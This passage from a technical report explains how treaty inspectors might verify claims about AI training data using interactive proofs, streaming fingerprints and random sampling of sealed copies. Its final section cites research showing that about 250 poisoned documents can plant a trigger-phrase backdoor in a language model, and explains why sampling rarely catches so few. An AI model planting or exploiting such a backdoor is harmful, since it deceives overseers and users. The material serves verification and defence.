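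With κ = 128, each bit of data becomes 384 bits, so the commitment to a petabyte takes 384 petabytes. The developer can instead commit in this way only to a 128-bit encryption key, which takes about 6 kilobytes, and send the dataset encrypted under that key. The commitment fixes the key, so the encrypted file can decrypt to only one dataset. The total is a petabyte and a few kilobytes, and by the counting argument, only compression could make it shorter.

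The inspector holds a petabyte that it cannot read, so it cannot do the input check itself. Das and colleagues instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The prover commits to its secret input before the verifier's first random challenge, and to each later message before the challenge that tests it. It then proves that the committed messages would have satisfied the GKR verifier. To do this, the prover divides the secret among five imaginary parties, simulates a joint computation by them, and commits to a record of what each one saw. The verifier inspects two of the records. If the claim is false, at least one of the ten pairs is inconsistent, and the verifier picks any given pair with probability at least 1/16. After 35 repetitions, a false claim survives this test about 10% of the time. Repeating the whole protocol reduces the error further.

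The result is sound against unbounded provers, but the communication is at least proportional to the length of the secret, multiplied by factors that depend on the depth, the precision and κ. Those factors matter because the last proof must check how the prover produced every committed bit. Even with the more efficient encryption, a common cipher such as AES needs a few dozen AND gates per bit of data. At one bit of communication per gate, a single repetition would take tens of petabytes.

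Interactive proofs that hold against unbounded provers are unlikely, in general, to be much shorter than the secrets they concern. In *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication*, Goldreich and Håstad (1997) showed that if an interactive proof can settle a type of question with c bits of communication, a machine can settle it alone in time exponential in roughly c. For example, deciding whether an m-bit secret with certain properties exists takes 2^m attempts by exhaustive search, so a proof much shorter than m bits would imply a much faster method. In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) counted only the bits the prover sends. They concluded that for NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, the prover probably cannot send much less than the solution itself. These results concern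 the worst case, and claims about training might allow shorter proofs.

A statistically binding commitment still needs a hardness assumption, but the developer relies on it instead of the inspector. The commitment binds the developer however much computing power it has, but hides the data only if the inspector's computing power is limited. *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) constructs the opposite kind, which hides the data even from an unbounded verifier but binds only a prover with limited computing power. A commitment has to bind only until the inspection is over, but it has to hide the data for as long as they are sensitive. A state that gives a rival its whole training set in encrypted form must therefore trust the cipher for decades.

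### Two provers who cannot communicate

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, removed the hardness assumption on both sides by splitting the prover in two. They compare the verifier to an interrogator who questions two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects can prepare a joint alibi for as long as they like, but they cannot talk once the questions begin. One prover commits to a value, and the other opens it.

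*Zero-Knowledge MIPs using Homomorphic Commitment Schemes* (2023) describes a version for field elements. In the field of 97 elements, suppose the provers want to commit to the last data entry, 7, and have agreed beforehand on a random pad, 30. An inspector sends the first prover a random number, 12, and the first prover replies with 12 × 7 + 30 = 114, which is 17 modulo 97. To open the commitment, the second prover tells another inspector the value 7 and the pad 30, and the inspectors check that 12 × 7 + 30 equals 17 modulo 97.

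Suppose the provers now want to switch to 8. The sum is then correct only if the pad is 17 − 12 × 8, which is 18 modulo 97. Computing this pad requires the number 12, which only the first prover has seen, so the second has to guess and succeeds with probability 1/97. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability is less than one in 10¹⁸. The original scheme of Ben-Or and colleagues uses digits modulo 3 and gives a cheater a 1/2 chance of success, which n repetitions reduce to 2⁻ⁿ.

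Each value from 0 to 96 has its own pad that gives the reply 17, so the commitment hides the entry perfectly. It also binds, because the prover that opens it does not know the question. This is harder to prove for quantum provers. Two classical openings would together reveal the inspector's number, but a quantum prover might be able to make either of two measurements and never both. Lunghi and colleagues proved that the advantage ε is still tiny, at most √2 × 2^(−n/2) for strings of n bits, compared with 2⁻ⁿ for classical cheaters.

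Committing to each entry separately takes as many field elements as the dataset has, but isolated provers can also make a short commitment. An inspector sends the first prover a random point, and the prover returns the value of the dataset's extension at that point. This value fits in eight bytes. Later the second prover, which does not know the point, hands over the dataset. By the bound in the last section, a substitute dataset chosen in advance has the same value at that point with probability at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The inspectors still receive the whole dataset at the opening. To avoid that, they would have to test whether the first prover answers from one fixed dataset or makes up a convenient value for each point.

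For a treaty, the hard part is keeping the provers apart, since both would be teams or machines of the same government. The commitment binds them only from the moment the first prover answers. If inspectors question both on one afternoon, months after training, the provers can agree on a false dataset the day before and commit to that. To bind them to the data really used, the first prover has to answer by the time training starts, and the second must not learn the question until the inspection. A state would therefore have to let its rival isolate some of its own staff or machines throughout a run that lasts months, and the rival would have to be sure that the question, a number only eight bytes long, had not reached them.

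*Defeating classical bit commitments with a quantum computer* mentions two ways of isolating the provers: enclosing them in Faraday cages, which block radio signals, or placing them far apart. Distance works because no message travels faster than light. Lunghi and colleagues placed their equipment in Geneva and Berne, 131 kilometres apart, so a signal between the sites needs at least 437 microseconds. To make a commitment last longer, the two sites took turns renewing it, and six rounds extended it to 2 milliseconds. Their security bound weakens quickly with each round, and they estimated that sites on opposite sides of the Earth could reach 212 milliseconds. Physicists have since sustained such commitments for a day, which is still much shorter than a training run.

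If inspectors instead locked away one prover's machine, with the dataset on it, on the day training starts, they would have a copy of the data that the developer cannot change. They could sample it without any commitment.

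## The view that the verifier should read all the data once

Locking away a machine with the data on it means guarding a petabyte until the inspection. An inspector can avoid this by reading the data once and keeping only a few hundred bytes. An unbounded prover is no more likely to fool this inspector than to fool one who kept everything.

The idea comes from cloud computing. Cormode, Thaler and Yi (2011), in *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, considered a business that cannot store its records, so it uploads them to a cloud provider, seeing each one as it goes out, and later asks questions about them. In a streaming interactive proof, the verifier makes a single pass over the data with very little memory and later questions the prover, who has kept everything. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive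 Proofs*, implemented GKR with such a verifier. In an AI inspection, the developer has the data first and shows them to the inspector. The proof works the same way as long as the verifier reads all the data before it reveals its random numbers.

### One running sum

GKR ends with a claim about the value of the data's extension at a random point. The verifier can draw that point before the data arrive, keep it secret, and reveal each coordinate only when its round comes.

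Call the point r. The verifier starts with F = 0, and for each entry with value a and binary label i it updates

F ← F + a · χᵢ(r)

The weight χᵢ(r) is a product with one factor for each digit of the label. The factor is rₖ if the k-th digit is 1, and 1 − rₖ if it is 0. On the earlier example, with the point (10, 20) and arithmetic modulo 97, the pass goes like this:

| Entry | Label | Weight | Added to F | F |
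|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 00 | 74 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 01 | 14 | 70 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 6 | 42 | 51 |

The verifier keeps 10, 20 and 51 and discards the list. These three numbers are enough to distinguish the honest prover, whose final claim is 51, from the two dishonest ones. The entries can arrive in any order because F is a sum.

For the petabyte dataset, the point has 48 coordinates, so the point and F together take 49 field elements, or 392 bytes. In general GKR, the last point lies on a line through two other points, b\* and c\*, but the verifier doesn't need to store them. When the proof reaches the last layer, the verifier can draw b\* and a nonzero t and set c\* = b\* + (r − b\*)/t. The line then passes through r at t, and c\* is still uniformly random to the prover.

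The verifier's pass over the data also does not depend on the question. Thaler, Roberts and colleagues (2012) point out in *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* that for many interactive proofs the parties can choose the problem after the verifier has extracted its secret from the data. An inspector could read the data this year and decide next year which claims about them to test.

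### Why a short secret binds an unbounded prover

F is a secret fingerprint of the data. Many other lists share it, including (3, 5, 5, 5), but the prover cannot tell which ones.

The extension of the list (3, 5, 5, 5) differs from that of the real data by x₁(3 − 5x₂), which is zero only when x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 20. The two extensions therefore agree at 193 of the 9,409 points, or about 2%. An unbounded prover could go through all 88.5 million lists, but would find no substitute whose extension agrees with the real one at more than 193 points. Before the proof begins, the prover has seen nothing that depends on the verifier's point, so it cannot calculate the point.

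If a cheater substitutes another dataset for the petabyte dataset after the pass, the check at the secret point misses the substitution with a probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, however many bytes differ. Using the larger prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, which Cormode, Thaler and Yi suggest for a smaller error, lowers the probability to below 10⁻³⁶ and increases the fingerprint to about 750 bytes. These probabilities cover only the substitution of data. The error from GKR's many layers adds to them, and for the billion-layer run it is much larger.

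*Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) builds a commitment from the same trick. To commit to one field element, the prover sends a long random string, then a position in the string and a correction, which together determine the element. The verifier takes a fingerprint of the string as it passes. The commitment is binding because the prover doesn't know the verifier's point, and this needs no assumption about the prover's computing power. Hiding does require a limit on the verifier's memory, because the verifier must be unable to store the string, which it receives before it learns the position. But the theorem uses a string whose length is the cube of the field's size, so committing to one number modulo 97 takes a string of 912,673 random numbers. For a field of size 2⁶¹ − 1, the string would be too long to send.

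### Each proof uses up a point

By the end of a proof, the verifier has revealed its point, or enough for the prover to work it out. If the verifier reused the point, the prover could switch to a list like (3, 5, 5, 5) and pass the input check with little computation. Once the point is known, a fingerprint is a far worse digest than a hash, because the cheater can change any number of entries and then adjust one more to restore the sum.

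Cormode, Thaler and Yi offer two remedies. The verifier can check several claims with one point if it runs their proofs in parallel, round by round. Each later claim needs its own fingerprint, computed during the pass, so an inspector who expects k later proofs draws k points before the data arrive. Storage is no obstacle, since a thousand fingerprints take 392 kilobytes, but the arithmetic grows in proportion to k, and the inspector has to guess k in advance. The verifier of Das and colleagues has a similar limit. It can compute the wiring values privately before it knows the input, but it has to store a fresh set for each execution.

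A proof that consists of a single message from the prover avoids the problem. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler explain that the prover learns nothing about the verifier's random numbers, as long as it doesn't find out whether the verifier accepted. The verifier can therefore use the same secret for many questions. These protocols exist for particular problems, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. For most of them, either the proof or the verifier's memory must grow at least as the square root of the data's length, which for a petabyte is about 12 million elements, or roughly 100 megabytes. That size is practical, but the protocols don't cover a whole training run.

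Splitting the run at checkpoints requires more fingerprints but doesn't slow the pass over the data. Each segment of training needs its own point, but each entry of the dataset belongs to one segment and so enters only one sum. Each checkpoint needs two fingerprints, one as the output of a segment and one as the input of the next. The verifier can compute both as it reads the checkpoint, then discard the checkpoint. For the eighty checkpoints in the earlier example, the verifier would read another 960 terabytes but store less than 100 kilobytes more.

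### What one pass over a petabyte costs

At 10 gigabytes per second, reading a petabyte takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. To keep up, the verifier has to process 1.4 billion field elements a second.

Applying the update rule directly takes about 48 multiplications per element. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, describes a method by Vu and colleagues that stores all the weights in a table and needs only a constant number. For a petabyte, that table would be larger than the dataset. Thaler also notes that a small memory is enough if the data arrive in a set order. A compromise that works in any order uses two tables of 134 megabytes each, one holding the products for the first 24 digits of the label and the other those for the last 24. Every weight is the product of one entry from each table.

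In the 2011 experiments, one core of an AMD Opteron processor handled about 21 million elements a second with the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler report 20 to 30 million, and found that memory access limited the speed. At seven bytes per element, 21 million a second is 147 megabytes per second, so a single core would need 79 days for a petabyte. Separate machines can process separate parts of the data and add up their results, so about 68 such cores would have finished in 28 hours. A year later Thaler and colleagues moved the protocols to a graphics processor and cut the verifier's time by a factor of about 100. A single card of the time could then have done the arithmetic, if the data had reached it fast enough.

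The arithmetic is now much faster than the storage. The hardware speeds in the table are manufacturers' figures, rounded, and the 50-terabyte column corresponds to a text corpus the size of Motif 3's.

| Reader | Speed | 1 PB | 50 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor core in the 2011 tests | 0.15 GB/s | 79 days | 4 days |
| One tape drive | 0.4 GB/s | 29 days | 35 hours |
| The speed assumed above | 10 GB/s | 28 hours | 83 minutes |
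| One fast solid-state drive | 14 GB/s | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| One 400-gigabit network link | 50 GB/s | 6 hours | 17 minutes |
| The memory of an Nvidia H100 accelerator | 3,350 GB/s | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |

Even ordinary hard disks are fast enough when read in parallel. Fifty 20-terabyte disks hold a petabyte, and at 250 megabytes per second each, reading them all takes 22 hours. Computing a thousand fingerprints would take about 1.4 trillion modular multiplications per second over the 28 hours, which a few current accelerators could do by a rough estimate.

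The prover does most of the computation. In the 2011 implementation of GKR, the prover took about nine minutes on a circuit of 16 million gates, while the verifier needed a hundredth of a second beyond its pass over the input. Thaler made the prover at least 200 times faster for circuits with regular wiring, but it was still up to ten times slower than a program that just evaluates the circuit. For a training run, a tenfold slowdown might cost more than the model is worth. The developer bears this cost however the inspector checks the input, so it counts against proving a whole run with GKR but has little to do with whether the inspector should read the data.

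### A certificate that lasts

*Memory Delegation* (Chung, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) also has a verifier that reads the data but cannot store them. The verifier keeps a short certificate, which, unlike a fingerprint, can be reused for any number of proofs. It uses the certificate to check an answer in time polylogarithmic in the length of the data. For computations that run well in parallel, the verifier sends one message and gets one back. The paper's schemes for arbitrary polynomial-time computations take four messages, or none from the verifier if one models a hash function as perfectly random. Feng-Hao Liu, a co-author, described the schemes in a talk listed in Brown University's *The 44th IPP Symposium*.

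These results depend on a hardness assumption, so they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler acknowledge that the results are stronger than their own in one respect, because the protocols remain reusable even if the prover learns whether the verifier accepted each proof. But the schemes relied on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, which made them far from practical in 2011. *Delegating RAM Computations* (Kalai and Paneth, 2015) improved on them so that the prover's work no longer always grows with the size of the stored data. Its scheme relies on the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations with small random errors added.

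The certificate offers little to an inspector who is going to read the data anyway. It saves computing a supply of fingerprints, which takes a few accelerators a day, but the inspector must then estimate what a rival's mathematicians can do. The certificate makes sense when nobody can bound the number of later proofs, or when the inspector already accepts such assumptions elsewhere in the agreement.

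### Data that change or appear during training

Developers rarely have a final dataset when training starts. They add sources, remove duplicates and fix errors for months. The verifier still needs only a single pass, because its update rule works for changes as well as for entries. To turn the 7 in the example into an 8, the developer sends the label 11 and the change +1. The verifier adds 6 and gets 57, which is the value for the new list. It doesn't need to remember the old entry, since the dataset is defined as the total of all the updates. If the developer misreports a change, the proof will fail because it will be about different data from the data used in training.

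The point has to stay secret until the last update, so a proof about the first month of training needs its own fingerprint. The inspector also has to allow for growth in the data when it draws the point. Two spare coordinates take 16 bytes and quadruple the amount of data the fingerprint can cover.

Reinforcement learning is harder, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run. The developer can stream the transcripts to the verifier as the model writes them, and 12 trillion tokens over 90 days come to about 6 megabytes per second, which is manageable. But a fingerprint fixes the transcripts' contents without showing that the model wrote them, so a developer could train on text from somewhere else and call it the model's output.

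The proof itself has to cover any training text that the model generates. Generating text is slow to prove directly because each token depends on the ones before it. If the transcript is part of the input, the circuit can check all the tokens at once by running the model over the finished text and confirming that each token is the one the model would have picked. This adds roughly one more run of the model to each training step, provided the parties have agreed beforehand on the random numbers used to choose between likely tokens. Human ratings, web pages and the output of other programs remain plain inputs, which the inspector can read but cannot recompute.

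### Reading the data again

An inspector who runs out of fingerprints must read the data again and check that the developer is showing the same data. One spare fingerprint is enough for this check. During the second pass, the inspector recomputes the value at the spare point and compares it with the old one, without ever revealing the point. The developer learns only that the comparison succeeded, which an honest developer already knew. Over m readings, the chance that a false dataset ever gets through is at most m times 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The inspector can therefore leave the data with the developer between visits.

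The verifier needs to read the data only once even if training makes several passes over it, because the circuit can reuse an input any number of times. If there are several inspectors, each needs its own fingerprint, because a state that uses an ally's point has to trust the ally not to have passed it on. But the same stream can go to all of them, so ten states can compute their fingerprints from a single pass.

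### The device that does the reading

This approach depends on keeping 48 numbers secret from when the data start to flow until the proof, which may be years later. The device that computes the fingerprint handles those numbers inside the developer's building, and the developer may not allow it there at all. A hidden transmitter or a predictable random-number generator would be enough to reveal the numbers. As the reuse problem shows, a cheater who knows them can fake the data with simple arithmetic, so a leak is worse for the inspector than a weakness in a hash function would be.

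The developer has the opposite worry, that a dishonest inspector will steal data. A fingerprint carries only one field element out of the building, but the inspector could choose the point to make that element valuable. If every coordinate is 0 or 1, the point is the label of a single entry, every other entry has weight zero, and the fingerprint is an exact copy of that seven-byte entry. A thousand such fingerprints could smuggle out 7 kilobytes, which is tiny next to a petabyte but could still matter if the inspector knew where to look. The larger risk is a device with hidden storage, which could copy far more.

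Neither side will trust a device that the other built alone. For similar equipment, arms-control specialists have proposed that the inspector bring several identical devices and let the host choose some to take apart. The inspector could generate the point only after the host has chosen, so that the host can't learn it by taking devices apart. The 48 coordinates need about 2,930 random bits, which an inspector without a trusted generator could get from about 1,130 rolls of a die.

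## The view that the verifier should sample a copy the prover cannot change

If an inspector has lasting access to a copy of the data that the developer cannot alter, it doesn't need to keep a point secret between the reading and the proof. It can draw its random numbers on the day of the inspection and announce them, because the developer can no longer fit the data to them. It can also look up a few entries at random instead of reading the whole copy, and let the developer prove the rest.

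Theorists call this oracle access. The verifier names a position and receives the entry stored there, and each query counts toward the verifier's work. Chen and colleagues stress that the access must be reliable, meaning that someone recorded the data before the verifier sent any queries. A sealed set of disks would qualify, no matter who guards it. If the developer instead answers the queries itself from a hash tree, the answers are reliable only as long as the developer cannot break the hash function.

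### What random lookups can find

Suppose a fraction δ of the entries breaks a rule. One random lookup misses the violation with probability 1 − δ, so k independent lookups find at least one bad entry with probability

1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ

For δ = 1%, 459 lookups find a bad entry with probability 99%, and 4,605 lookups miss every bad entry with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the dataset. If the petabyte consists of ten billion web pages of 100 kilobytes each, 4,605 pages come to 460 megabytes, and the same number of pages would be enough for a dataset a thousand times larger. The developer's computing power doesn't matter either, because the pages were fixed before the inspector drew the sample.

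With lookups alone, the verifier can test compliance with rules that apply to one entry at a time, such as a ban on pages from a certain source, and can compare a file that the developer presents with the sealed copy. The verifier cannot test whether a model's weights came from the data, because that depends on all the entries together.

Random lookups also cannot do GKR's input check as it stands. Changing one element of the petabyte dataset would almost certainly change the value of the dataset's extension at a random point, but a random lookup has only a 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁴ chance of finding that element. A verifier that reads only a sample therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee.

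### Proofs of proximity

The weaker guarantee concerns distance. Two lists of the same length are ε-far from each other if they differ in more than a fraction ε of their positions. A list is ε-far from a property if it is ε-far from every list that has the property. In a proof of proximity, the verifier has oracle access to the list and exchanges messages with the prover. If the list has the property and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts. If the list is ε-far from the property, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol reduces the error. If the list lacks the property but is close to one that has it, the verifier may accept or reject.

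Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld first studied proofs of proximity. In *Interactive proofs of proximity*, Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013) constructed them for every property that a low-depth circuit can decide. Their work borrows from property testing, the study of algorithms that judge a large object from a few random samples. In *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, Goldreich (2026) prefers to think of a proof of proximity as a property tester that gets help from an untrusted prover.

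For a training claim, the property would be that the stated procedure turns the dataset into W\*. An inspector who accepts learns that the copy is within ε of some dataset that leads to W\*. At ε = 1%, the petabyte copy could lack 10 terabytes of the data that went into the model. At four bytes per token, that is 2.5 trillion tokens, three times the pretraining set of Metis-1.6. The inspector therefore wants a far smaller ε.

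### From one exact check to many approximate ones

The 2013 protocol starts by running GKR without the input check, but one run is not enough. If the copy is far from every valid dataset, the final claim is probably false for the copy, but it may happen to be true for one of the copy's enormous number of near neighbours, which are invalid too. The copy would then differ from that neighbour in only a few places, and random lookups would probably miss them.

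The remedy is to run GKR t times in parallel, which gives t points, each with a claimed value. The probability that all t claims are true for a particular invalid neighbour shrinks exponentially as t grows. Goldreich sums this probability over all such neighbours that differ from the copy in at most a fraction η of entries. For a list of n bits, the total is small once t is proportional to ηn · log n. With high probability, no such neighbour satisfies all t claims. Making them true would therefore require changing more than a fraction η of the copy, and random lookups can detect errors that widespread.

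The second half of the protocol checks the claims by shrinking the data. For example, for the single claim f(10, 20) = 51, with arithmetic modulo 97, the data (3, 5, 2, 7) form two rows, (3, 5) and (2, 7).

1. The prover sends the value of each row's own extension at 20, which is 43 for the first row and 5 for the second. The verifier checks that they combine to the claimed value: 43 × (1 − 10) + 5 × 10 = −337, which is 51.
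2. The verifier draws two random multipliers, 4 and 9. The prover replies with the combined row 4 × (3, 5) + 9 × (2, 7) = (30, 83). The verifier checks that the extension of this row at 20 equals 4 × 43 + 9 × 5, which is 23.
3. The verifier picks a random column, say the second, looks up 5 and 7 in the sealed copy, and checks that 4 × 5 + 9 × 7 = 83.

In the earlier example, the prover with no data ended with the false claim f(10, 20) = 5. It can send 43 and 78, which combine to 5, and then the row (30, 14), which passes the second check. But the sealed copy gives 83 in the second column, not 14, so a lookup there exposes the prover, while a lookup in the first column would not. The prover can move the error to the first column or spread it over both, but every row that passes the second check contains an error.

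With only one claim, a cheater might need just one wrong column among millions, but with t claims the errors have to be more widespread, so a modest number of lookups finds one. The verifier doesn't know whether the errors are concentrated in a few rows or scattered over many, so it guesses how many rows to combine, which requires extra repetitions.

This version, with the data in a single square, needs roughly n^(3/4) queries and as much communication. For the petabyte dataset, each comes to about 41 billion elements, or 290 gigabytes. The full protocol needs less of both because the prover doesn't send the combined row. The two parties treat that row as a new, smaller dataset and fold it repeatedly, and the prover sends only the final, shortest row. To check an entry of that row, the verifier looks up all the original entries that went into it.

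### Twelve million lookups

Rothblum and colleagues achieve roughly √n queries and √n communication for properties that a low-depth circuit can decide. For the petabyte dataset, √n is about 12 million elements, or 84 megabytes. If a hard disk manages 150 scattered reads per second, fifty disks can read 12 million elements in about 27 minutes, compared with 22 hours to read everything on them.

The parties can also set the protocol's free parameter η to get fewer queries and a longer conversation, or the reverse. The table leaves out factors that depend on log n and circuit depth.

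| Lookups in the copy | Length of the conversation | Difference the proof may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 elements (70 KB) | 100 GB | 100 GB |
| 12 million elements (84 MB) | 84 MB | 84 MB |
| 1 billion elements (7 GB) | 1 MB | 1 MB |

The omitted factors could easily multiply these numbers by hundreds or thousands, even for a simple property. In *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead*, Rothblum and Rothblum (2026) reduced part of this overhead to powers of logarithms, but the conversation between prover and verifier still grows in proportion to the circuit's depth.

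Sampling a fixed copy is impractical for the billion-layer training run. For the lookups to work, the parallel GKR runs have to exclude every dataset that differs from the copy in at most some number of elements, say 80. Each additional element that may differ multiplies the number of such datasets by about 2⁹⁸, counting both which element changes and which of 2⁵⁶ values it takes. One GKR run of that length lets a false claim through with a probability of one in nine million, or about 2⁻²³. Each element therefore requires more than four runs at 3 terabytes each, and 80 elements require about a petabyte of messages. Even then, the verifier would need more than 12 terabytes of lookups to find so small a difference, so it would be better off reading all the data.

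The method suits claims that a shallow circuit can check by examining many entries in parallel, such as how many tokens the dataset contains, how much of it is duplicated, and whether any page includes a given phrase. The developer could prove such claims about the data without redoing any of the training.

### Why the cost cannot fall much further

A better protocol could remove the extra factors but probably not the trade-off in the table. In *Verifiable Outsourcing of Computation*, Ron Rothblum (2015) proves with Yael Kalai that for some easily decided properties, the number of queries q times the bits of communication c must be at least proportional to n. (Guy Rothblum is the co-author of the 2013 paper.) The proof assumes that exponentially hard pseudorandom generators exist, meaning generators whose output takes time exponential in the seed length to tell from random strings.

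The argument relies on placing information where the verifier is unlikely to look. Suppose a list contains 4q strings from such a generator, protected by an error-correcting code, followed by the 4q seeds that produced them. A verifier that makes q queries leaves at least three quarters of the seeds unread. Suppose we then replace one of the strings with a string whose seed is missing. The prover cannot tell which string was replaced, so it cannot direct the verifier to the missing seed, and the verifier will probably accept without looking there. The c bits of conversation then prove that a string came from the generator, although the verifier had no access to its seed. A result of the kind Goldreich and Håstad proved implies that a machine could decide this without a prover in time exponential in roughly c. If the generator is exponentially hard, c must be at least proportional to the length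 of a seed, which is about n/q.

An inspector who uses a proof of proximity does not rely on this assumption. If it is false, more efficient proofs may exist, but the existing ones remain sound. Some lower bounds for protocols with few rounds also hold without any assumption. Rothblum and colleagues show that for some properties, any two-round protocol needs queries and communication totaling about √n, up to logarithmic factors.

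Assuming a limit on the prover's computing power does reduce the queries and communication needed. Rothblum notes that methods by Kilian and Micali then give arguments of proximity in which both grow only as a power of log n. For a petabyte, that could mean thousands of queries instead of millions, and the depth of the training run would matter far less.

The bounds also describe the worst case. Rothblum and colleagues found much more efficient proofs for particular functions, such as majority, which is 1 when more than half the bits in a list are 1. Many rules about training data have this form because they limit the share of documents of a given kind.

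### Proving a share of the data

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies claims about averages. Its main application is a model's test score, which is the average of a list with a 1 or a 0 for each question. Labels on the documents in a sealed copy form the same kind of list, with a 1 for each document that contains, say, computer code.

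The verifier should accept a claim that is off by at most ε꜀ and reject one that is off by more than ε_f. The tolerance gap g is the difference between the two. Suppose the inspector accepts errors of up to one percentage point and rejects errors of more than two, so that g is 1%. An inspector working alone would have to label on the order of 1/g² = 10,000 documents. With the developer's help, it needs about 1/g:

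1. The inspector sends a short description of about 10,000 random positions in the copy.
2. The developer returns a label for each of those documents.
3. The inspector checks that the share of 1s is close to the claimed share, then labels a few hundred of the documents itself and compares.

If the claimed share is off by more than two percentage points but the developer's labels still match it, about 1% of the labels or more must be false, because the documents are a fair sample. By the formula above, 459 random checks then find a false label with probability 99%. The 10,000 documents may still be unrepresentative by chance, but the inspector can make that as unlikely as they wish by sampling more positions, which adds work for the developer.

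Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better than order 1/g for the verifier, or order 1/g² for both parties together. They also shorten the messages to about 1/g. The developer also labels only 10,000 documents instead of ten billion, which matters if the labelling needs experts.

Experts disagree, however, and an honest developer should not fail an inspection because of it. Couteau and colleagues allow the two sides' labels to differ on a fraction ρ of the documents, and the protocol then works if the gap g is more than 2ρ. If the inspector's and developer's panels disagree on 2% of documents, the inspector can't use a gap of 1%, and a gap of 10% requires roughly three times as many checks as it would with perfect agreement. For rules about dangerous content, this disagreement may limit the precision of an inspection more than the number of lookups does.

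### Computations that consult people or databases

A share is an average, but a rule might combine judgements in more complicated ways. An auditor could ask whether each document is dangerous, then ask where the dangerous ones came from, and use both sets of answers to decide whether the dataset complies. Chen and colleagues model such a procedure as a circuit that sends questions to an oracle, which could be a human panel or a database such as the web. GKR cannot cover the panel's judgement because nobody can write it as additions and multiplications.

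They solve this for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that there is no general solution without some condition of this kind. For instance, if a procedure asks whether the number of dangerous documents is even, one wrong answer changes the result, so the verifier has to check every answer.

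In the simplest case, no question depends on an earlier answer. The prover runs the whole procedure and records every question with its answer. The two parties then run a proof of proximity for the claim that this record leads to the stated output. At the end, the verifier needs a few entries of the record, which only the prover has, so it asks the prover for them. It checks the answers by putting the same questions to the panel, and uses GKR to confirm that they are the questions the procedure should have asked. For an error of 2^(−σ), the verifier consults the panel a number of times proportional to σ/ε. With ten billion judgements, ε = 1% and σ = 20, that is a constant multiple of 2,000 consultations.

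If later questions depend on earlier answers, a cheating prover could choose among many lists of earlier answers after seeing the verifier's challenges, because the proof about the later questions guarantees only that the earlier answers are close to the true ones. The short checksums described earlier prevent this. The prover sends a checksum of each group of answers at the start, and at most one list near the true one matches each checksum.

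These protocols are sound against unbounded provers, but the conversation grows in proportion to εℓD, where ℓ is the number of judgements and D is the depth of the circuit. With ten billion judgements and ε = 1%, that is 100 million times the depth. Chen and colleagues also give an argument in which the prover commits to its record with a hash tree. It takes a constant number of rounds and has no εℓD term. Both versions need a similar number of judgements from the panel, so the hash function reduces the inspector's computing and communication but saves little of its experts' time.

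Training itself is not robust in this sense. Changing one example usually changes the final weights slightly, so a claim that the weights are exactly W\* depends on every entry.

### 250 documents in ten billion

The difficulty with sampling is that a small change to the data can have a large effect on the model. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. That number hardly changed across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. The backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish, and they did not test models as large as a treaty would cover. But even if a subtler backdoor took a hundred times as many documents, they would still be a tiny part of a petabyte.

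In a dataset of ten billion documents, 250 are a fraction of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The 4,605 lookups that find a 1% violation almost with certainty would find one of them with a probability of about one in 8,700. For a probability of 99%, the inspector needs

k = ln(100) / (2.5 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 184 million documents

or about 18 terabytes at 100 kilobytes each. If the inspector is only comparing the developer's file with the sealed copy, this is feasible, since a computer can read 18 terabytes in half an hour at 10 gigabytes per second. If people have to judge the documents, one minute for each comes to about 1,500 person-years, and a well-made poisoned document may look harmless to the person who reads it.

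A proof of proximity doesn't help here either, because the version with 12 million lookups may miss differences of up to 84 megabytes, and the 250 documents amount to 25 megabytes.

One reply is that some rules don't need this precision. If an agreement limits the total volume of training data, 250 extra documents don't matter, and a developer who wants a real advantage has to add a large share, which sampling finds easily. An error of 1% in a count of 12 trillion tokens is 120 billion tokens, and a treaty could set its limit to allow for that. The same is true of rules about the proportion of some broad type of material. It is less clear whether this reply covers Choi and colleagues' example of texts on writing cyber-exploits, because whether a 1% tolerance is safe there depends on how much such text makes a model dangerous, which is an empirical question.

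For rules that a computer can check, an error-correcting code can also turn small violations into large ones. Rothblum uses such a code to speed up verifiers that read the whole input, and it also works for a sealed copy. Suppose the copy holds the dataset in encoded form, perhaps at twice the length. The code spreads every entry over the whole file, so the encodings of two datasets that differ in a single document differ in a substantial fraction of their positions. The developer then proves that the copy is close to the encoding of some dataset in which no document matches a forbidden pattern. If even one document matches, the copy is far from every such encoding, and the verifier rejects with high probability after about √n lookups. The developer can do the encoding itself, because no file is close to the encodings of two different datasets.

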